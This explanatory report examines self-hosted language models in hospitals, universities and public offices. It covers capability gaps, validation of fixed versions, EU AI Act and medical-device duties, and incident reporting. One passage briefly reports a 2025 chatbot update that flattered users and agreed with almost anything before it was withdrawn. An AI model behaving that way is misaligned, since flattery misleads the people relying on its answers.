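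Llama 3.3 (December 2024) and GPT-4.1 (April 2025) are both old, and today's small open-weight models have higher ratings than either. The team ran Llama through a hosting company, so the result reflects the model rather than a hospital's server. It tested only reports that contained a mistake, so a model that flagged every report would have scored 100 percent. The results are still useful for comparing the two models. The open-weight model missed more mistakes, but neither was good enough to replace a second reader.

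Leitch's tests are closer to university teaching. In 53 of them, a model had to turn a written description into a diagram of causes and effects, as students do in courses on system dynamics, which models feedback in things like economies and fisheries. The hosted models solved 75 to 89 percent of these tests, and the best local model, a heavily compressed Kimi K2.5, solved 77 percent. Kimi took about 150 seconds per test, and the best hosted model took 17.

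The gap was much larger than average on one kind of task. In eight of the tests, the model received an existing diagram and some new text, and had to add the new links without losing the old ones. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all eight. Kimi K2.5 solved one and Qwen 3.5 none, although another open-weight model, GLM-5, solved six. The local models tended to drop old links and invent links that didn't belong. Leitch ran each test only once and gave Kimi K2.5 little room for long prompts, which may have hurt its score. But hospitals have many tasks like this, such as adding two drugs to a medication list without losing the other nine. A hospital should test a local model on such lists before trusting it with them.

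Leitch also tested language models as coaches that help a student build a model or repair a faulty one. The best local models gave good advice on the first steps every time but found the faults in only half the cases. These results cover only local models, so they do not measure the gap with hosted ones, but they suggest that a university relying on local models should not promise students help with finding faults.

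Fewer comparisons cover government work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark of 206 professional tasks in fields such as law, finance and biology. They left out government because they wanted the fields where the best models would make the most difference. They also think many tasks already do not justify the price of Fable 5.2. Routine official letters may well be among them, but a benchmark that excludes government cannot show whether they are.

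### When a weaker model does harm

A weaker model does more harm only if its extra errors get past the people who check its work. The expected number of harmful errors is the number of tasks, times the model's rate of serious errors, times the share of those errors that the checkers miss. The table applies this formula to 1,000 discharge letters, using invented serious-error rates of 2 percent for a hosted model and 3 percent for a local one.

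| Model | Serious errors | Left if doctors catch 90 percent | Left if doctors catch 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| Local | 30 | 3 | 12 |

In this example, the quality of the checking matters more than the choice of model. The local model with careful doctors leaves 3 errors, and the hosted model with careless ones leaves 8. A better model may also lead to worse checking, because people tend to check less carefully when a tool is usually right. If doctors caught 90 percent of the local model's errors but only 80 percent of the hosted model's, the letters would contain 3 errors with the local model and 4 with the hosted one. This is a reason to measure how well staff check, but not a reason to choose a worse model, since a model that is wrong too often can take more time to correct than it saves.

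Readers are most likely to miss a model's errors when they lack the knowledge to check its output. A doctor who has just treated a patient can spot a wrong dose in a summary, but the patients in the Zurich study's scenarios could not tell a harmful answer about wound care from a good one. A pupil has the same difficulty with a wrong explanation, and someone who receives a mistaken refusal of benefits may accept it. The capability gap matters a great deal when text goes straight to such readers, and an institution with only a weak local model should probably not offer that service.

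The gap also matters when output would take too long to check or when an agent acts before anyone reviews its work. A reviewer is unlikely to compare a summary of a 300-page file with every page of the original. For short drafts that an expert reads before sending, a model 15 points below the best one may be good enough.

A local model's performance is harder to judge on rare cases. It may match a hosted model on a hundred ordinary hernia letters and fail on the one patient with an unusual metabolic disease. An average score hides that failure, and the doctor may know too little about the disease to notice it. A hospital that tests a local model should therefore include a higher proportion of rare cases than it normally sees.

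### Compared with what

The full capability gap between a self-hosted model and the best hosted model matters only when the institution could lawfully buy the hosted model and would do so. Health, government and education laws rarely rule out every hosted service, so this is often the right comparison. An institution that self-hosts for independence should weigh the lost capability against that independence. It should compare its self-hosted model with the best hosted model available in its region under retention terms it accepts, which may not be the newest.

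If a strict rule or an isolated network excludes every hosted model, the alternative to a self-hosted model may be no model at all. The closest evidence on that choice comes from *Evaluating Locally Run Large Language Models* (Buhr, Seifen and colleagues, 2025), a study at a university hospital in Mainz, Germany. The researchers gave the notes of 30 real ear, nose and throat patients to three small models running on an ordinary laptop. Three consultants rated the models' diagnoses and treatment advice alongside those of the doctors who had treated the patients. They considered the doctors' advice hazardous in 1 percent of ratings, compared with 32 percent for Mistral Nemo, 47 percent for Gemma 2 and 54 percent for Llama 3.

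These alarming figures overstate the danger of using a local model today. The three models date from 2024, and Epoch rates them between 116 and 120. A single $2,000 graphics card can now run Qwen 3.6 35B, which scores about 25 points higher. The consultants also recognised nearly all the machine-written answers as such, which may have influenced their ratings.

Buhr and colleagues compared a model alone with a doctor alone, but a hospital needs to compare doctors who use the model with doctors who do not. The consultants said that the models' advice might have changed their opinion in only 1 to 4 percent of ratings, so experienced doctors would probably have ignored most of the bad advice and gained little from the good. A junior doctor on a night shift might rely on the advice more, which would increase both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice.

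For writing tasks, a modest local model is easier to justify over having no model. The doctor already knows what should be in the discharge letter, and a draft that needs two corrections may still save ten minutes. Doctors writing unaided also leave things out, especially when they are tired, and a late letter can harm a patient whose family doctor does not yet know about a new drug. A local model is worth having if its drafts, once checked, contain at most as many serious errors as letters written without it, and if checking takes less time than writing.

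The third alternative is that staff use personal accounts without permission. A doctor whose hospital offers no model, or a poor one, can paste a letter into a consumer chatbot on a phone. The hospital then has no contract that covers the data and no log to check if something goes wrong, and the consumer service may train on the text. The chatbot may also give a better answer than the hospital's own model, which makes the habit hard to stop. Staff rarely report breaking a rule, so hospitals probably underestimate how common this is.

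Compared with this alternative, a local model can improve privacy even if it is clearly weaker than a hosted one, but only if staff switch to it. At Magdeburg, only about a fifth of the target group had registered two months after launch, and the survey does not show what the others used, if anything. A large capability gap can therefore undermine the purpose of self-hosting, because each doctor who abandons the local model for a personal account sends patient data to a company the hospital did not choose.

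An institution could ask staff anonymously, before and after it introduces a local model, which AI tools they use for which tasks. If many still use personal AI accounts afterwards, a hosted model under a proper contract would probably protect patients' data better than the local server does. Where the law or an isolated network rules out a hosted model, the institution can move to a newer open-weight model or share a larger one with neighbouring institutions.

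## Errors, updates and incident reports when the institution runs the model

Suppose a hospital's own model summarises the file of a patient who is allergic to penicillin and leaves the allergy out. Nobody has misused the model, so guard models and abuse-monitoring logs are no help. If the doctor who signs the discharge letter also misses the omission, the family doctor may prescribe amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, a week later. The hospital then has to find out why the model failed and whether it will fail again.

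### How a provider corrects a hosted model

Many customers use the same version of a hosted model, so a fault that each customer rarely sees can still produce enough complaints for the provider to notice. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it, and users did not have to install anything.

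Providers are slower to find less obvious faults. In August and September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse, and the company took weeks to identify the bugs. Anthropic said its privacy controls had limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the problem. An allergy missing from a patient summary is even harder to notice, because the summary reads well and no misuse classifier would flag it. The provider would probably hear about it only if a customer complained.

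A hospital that self-hosts needs someone to collect error reports from staff, follow the developer's announcements, test new versions and restore the old one if a new one does worse. Owners often neglect this work. The scans of exposed Ollama servers, for example, showed that owners often neglected security fixes.

Few hospitals could remove the fault from the model's weights, but they can often work around it. For example, ordinary software can copy the allergy list from the patient's record straight into the letter, so the model never handles it. This works equally well with a hosted model.

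### Validating a version that does not change

Self-hosting has an advantage here because the hospital decides when its model changes. If a model omits the allergy from a share p of letters, the chance that n test letters all include it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. To be 95 percent confident that the model omits fewer than 1 allergy in 1,000, the hospital therefore needs about 3,000 test letters with no omissions. Software can do much of the checking by comparing the letters with the correct list in the record.

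The result holds only for the version the hospital tested. If a provider replaced its model every three months, the hospital would need 12,000 letters a year for the same confidence. Providers reduce this problem by offering dated versions that customers can keep using until the provider retires them. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it does so. Answers can also get worse while the version's name stays the same, as happened when Anthropic had bugs in 2025.

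A local model's behaviour can change even when its weights stay the same. The hospital therefore also has to record the level of quantisation, the software that runs the model, the instructions added to each prompt and any guidelines retrieved. A change to any of these is a reason to repeat the test. Changes in the patient files can also cause errors. For example, if a new record system stores allergies in a different field, an unchanged model may start to miss them, so the hospital should keep testing a small sample of recent letters.

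A fixed version also keeps its faults. Each replacement means another round of testing, which gives a busy hospital a reason to postpone it.

### Provider and deployer under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role, and an institution can count as a provider without selling anything. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system for one's own use. A hospital that builds a summariser from Llama's weights and runs it under its own name is therefore probably both a provider and a deployer (a professional user) under the Act. Meta supplies only the model, which, according to the Commission, becomes an AI system when someone adds further components such as a user interface.

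An institution can become an AI Act provider without self-hosting. The European Commission's *Article 25* treats it as a provider if it puts its name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A university that used a general hosted chatbot to mark exams could meet the last condition. The chatbot's original provider would then have to disclose known failure modes and help with testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

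Most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as deciding who receives public benefits or marking students' work. Annex I lists product laws, including the one on medical devices, and AI in a product covered by these laws can be high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment. Summarising a discharge letter is not an Annex III use, so the hospital's summariser is high-risk only if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

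Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, document and test it, collect experience from its use and correct faults. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. An institution that self-hosts normally controls all of these logs.

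Updating a high-risk system can require a new assessment if the update is a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. An institution could avoid some new assessments by describing planned model replacements in the first one, but how much it may plan in advance is unclear. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this question in June, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE.

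The Act also regulates general-purpose models themselves, so an institution that changes a model's weights may count as the provider of a new model. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, explains that not every modification has this effect. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of roughly one third of the computing power used for the original training. A hospital that fine-tunes Llama on several thousand letters uses a tiny fraction of that.

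### Open-source exemptions

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains that the Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under its prohibitions or transparency rules. An institution therefore cannot avoid the high-risk duties by choosing open weights.

Developers of open-source general-purpose models have lighter duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of their training data, according to the French consultancy inno3. But they do not have to give institutions that build on the model the technical documentation that a closed developer must provide. A hospital may therefore know less about an open model's weaknesses than a closed model's, even though it has taken on more responsibility for the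 open one.

Article 25 might partly fill this gap. It requires the AI Act provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs. The exception for open-source suppliers does not cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the article would require a benefits office that built a high-risk system on Llama to have such an agreement with Meta, even if its only dealing with Meta was downloading the model. Meta has little reason to negotiate with every such office.

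### What the 2026 amendment postponed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules in July 2026. It cites missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one of these standards, on quality management, had been published by October, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

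| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of serious incidents (Article 73) | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk products in Annex I, including medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems for public authorities | August 2, 2030 | Unchanged |

The duty to report serious incidents already applies, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not yet, so there seems to be nothing to report under it until December 2027.

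High-risk systems already in use when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change, but a private university that installed an exam-marking model in 2026 could stay outside the rules as long as it didn't significantly change the design. This gives it a legal reason to keep old weights even when newer ones would make fewer mistakes.

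### When a hospital's model is a medical device

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) classes software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. A general writing assistant does not become a medical device just because a doctor uses it, but a model that the hospital sets up to recommend drugs almost certainly is one. A discharge summariser is harder to classify because it may only shorten text, yet it also selects facts that another doctor will rely on for treatment. Software that supplies information for treatment decisions normally falls into a risk class that requires assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale.

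Article 5(5) of the regulation lets a hospital make and use its own devices without this assessment. The hospital still has to meet the relevant safety requirements, run a quality management system, document the device, review how it performs in use and correct faults. It also has to justify why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs, which will become harder as companies sell more certified summarisers. The hospital may not transfer the device to another legal entity.

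Such an in-house device needs no outside assessment, so it apparently does not count as high-risk under the AI Act. A hospital that builds its own summariser can therefore face fewer formal checks than a company that sells the same software.

The AI Act's role in this area may shrink further. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a section of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports. The July amendment did not make this change.

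### Who learns about the missing allergy

The doctor who signs the letter has the best chance of catching the omission, but missing information is harder to spot than a wrong statement. If the doctor misses it, the family doctor, a pharmacist or the patient would have to notice. An automatic comparison between the letter and the record would catch most omissions, but not those of allergies that appear only in free-text notes.

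Once the hospital knows of the error, it should first warn the patient and the family doctor and correct the letter, then search recent letters for the same fault. German law requires doctors to tell patients about circumstances suggesting a treatment error if the patient asks or if telling them is necessary to avert a danger to health. Whether the error must also be reported to an authority depends on the summariser's legal status.

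| Status of the summariser | Who reports to an authority | Who is warned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary writing tool | Nobody, under the AI Act or device law | Nobody outside the case |
| Hospital's in-house device | The hospital, if national law requires it | Others only if the authority acts |
| Company's certified device | The company, normally within 15 days | Its customers, if it corrects the device |

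The medical device regulation requires the company to report incidents that led, or might have led, to serious harm. For in-house devices, it leaves reporting to national law. Germany, for example, requires professional users of medical devices to report suspected serious incidents.

The AI Act would add no reporting duty in this case, even if the summariser were a high-risk device. The European Commission's *Article 73* limits incident reporting under the Act for medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers harm to health.

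A benefits office would be in a different position after December 2027. If its local model wrongly left a disability out of applicants' files and the office refused them benefits, this could be a serious incident involving fundamental rights. Article 73 of the AI Act gives providers up to 15 days to report such an incident, and less for deaths and the most widespread harms. But it covers systems "placed on the Union market", which the Act defines as commercial supply, so read literally it leaves out a system that an office builds only for itself. The office would still have to report under Article 26, which requires a deployer to inform the provider and then the national authority. Since the office is its own provider, in practice it would report to the authority, which then notifies the Commission.

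None of these rules requires anyone to warn other institutions that run the same weights in their own software. The hospital could not easily warn them itself, because no public list exists of who has downloaded a model. It could post a warning on the page where the developer publishes the weights, but other hospitals might never look there.

When each hospital runs its own model, an error they share can be too rare at any one of them to stand out. Suppose each of fifty hospitals writes 2,000 letters a year for patients with drug allergies, and the same model omits the allergy from 0.5 percent of them. If doctors catch eight of the ten omissions at each hospital, two letters still go out without the allergy. Two cases a year look like ordinary human slips. Across all fifty hospitals there are 100, enough to reveal a pattern if someone collects them and knows which model each hospital used.

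### Incident registers

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says the Act's incident reports are meant to help authorities identify harmful patterns early. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the EU also wants its reporting to fit with international efforts such as the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. But the OECD's monitor relies on news reports, so it is unlikely to include a missing allergy that a pharmacist notices in time. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, accepts submissions from anyone but also depends largely on press coverage.

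Patient-safety registers are more promising. Germany's Krankenhaus-CIRS-Netz collects anonymous reports of errors and near misses from hospitals, and the English health service runs a national system called Learn from Patient Safety Events. Staff can report a missing allergy to these registers whether or not the summariser is a medical device. But each report would have to name the model, its version and quantisation, and the software around it, or the 100 omissions would look like unrelated mistakes by doctors instead of a fault in the model.

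Such a register could also let hospitals list the models they run, so that its staff could warn those using a faulty one. This would cost little compared with running the models. But hospital staff would report only the errors they notice and have time to describe, so a rare fault might still go unreported for years.

### A common operator

An operator that runs the model for many institutions already knows who uses which version. It can test a correction once, install it for everyone and restore the previous version if the correction fails. GWDG could do this for the universities that use *Chat AI*, and ITZBund could do it for German federal agencies. Neither would necessarily discover an error like the missing allergy on its own. GWDG keeps no chat histories, so it would depend on users' reports, much as a provider with zero data retention does.

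Medical-device law makes the same arrangement harder for independent hospitals. The exemption for in-house devices applies only within a single legal entity, so an operator that supplied a summariser to fifty separate hospitals would need to have it certified if it counted as a medical device. Certification takes time and money, but it would make the operator responsible for reporting serious incidents and correcting the device at every hospital. If the summariser did not count as a device, the hospitals would have to write those duties into their contract with the operator.

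Hospitals that share a version also share its faults, so a bad update could start omitting allergies from letters at all fifty hospitals on the same morning. Hospitals running separate copies would probably install the update at different times. The operator could limit the damage by giving each update to two hospitals first and checking the allergy list in every letter against the patient's record before releasing it to the rest.
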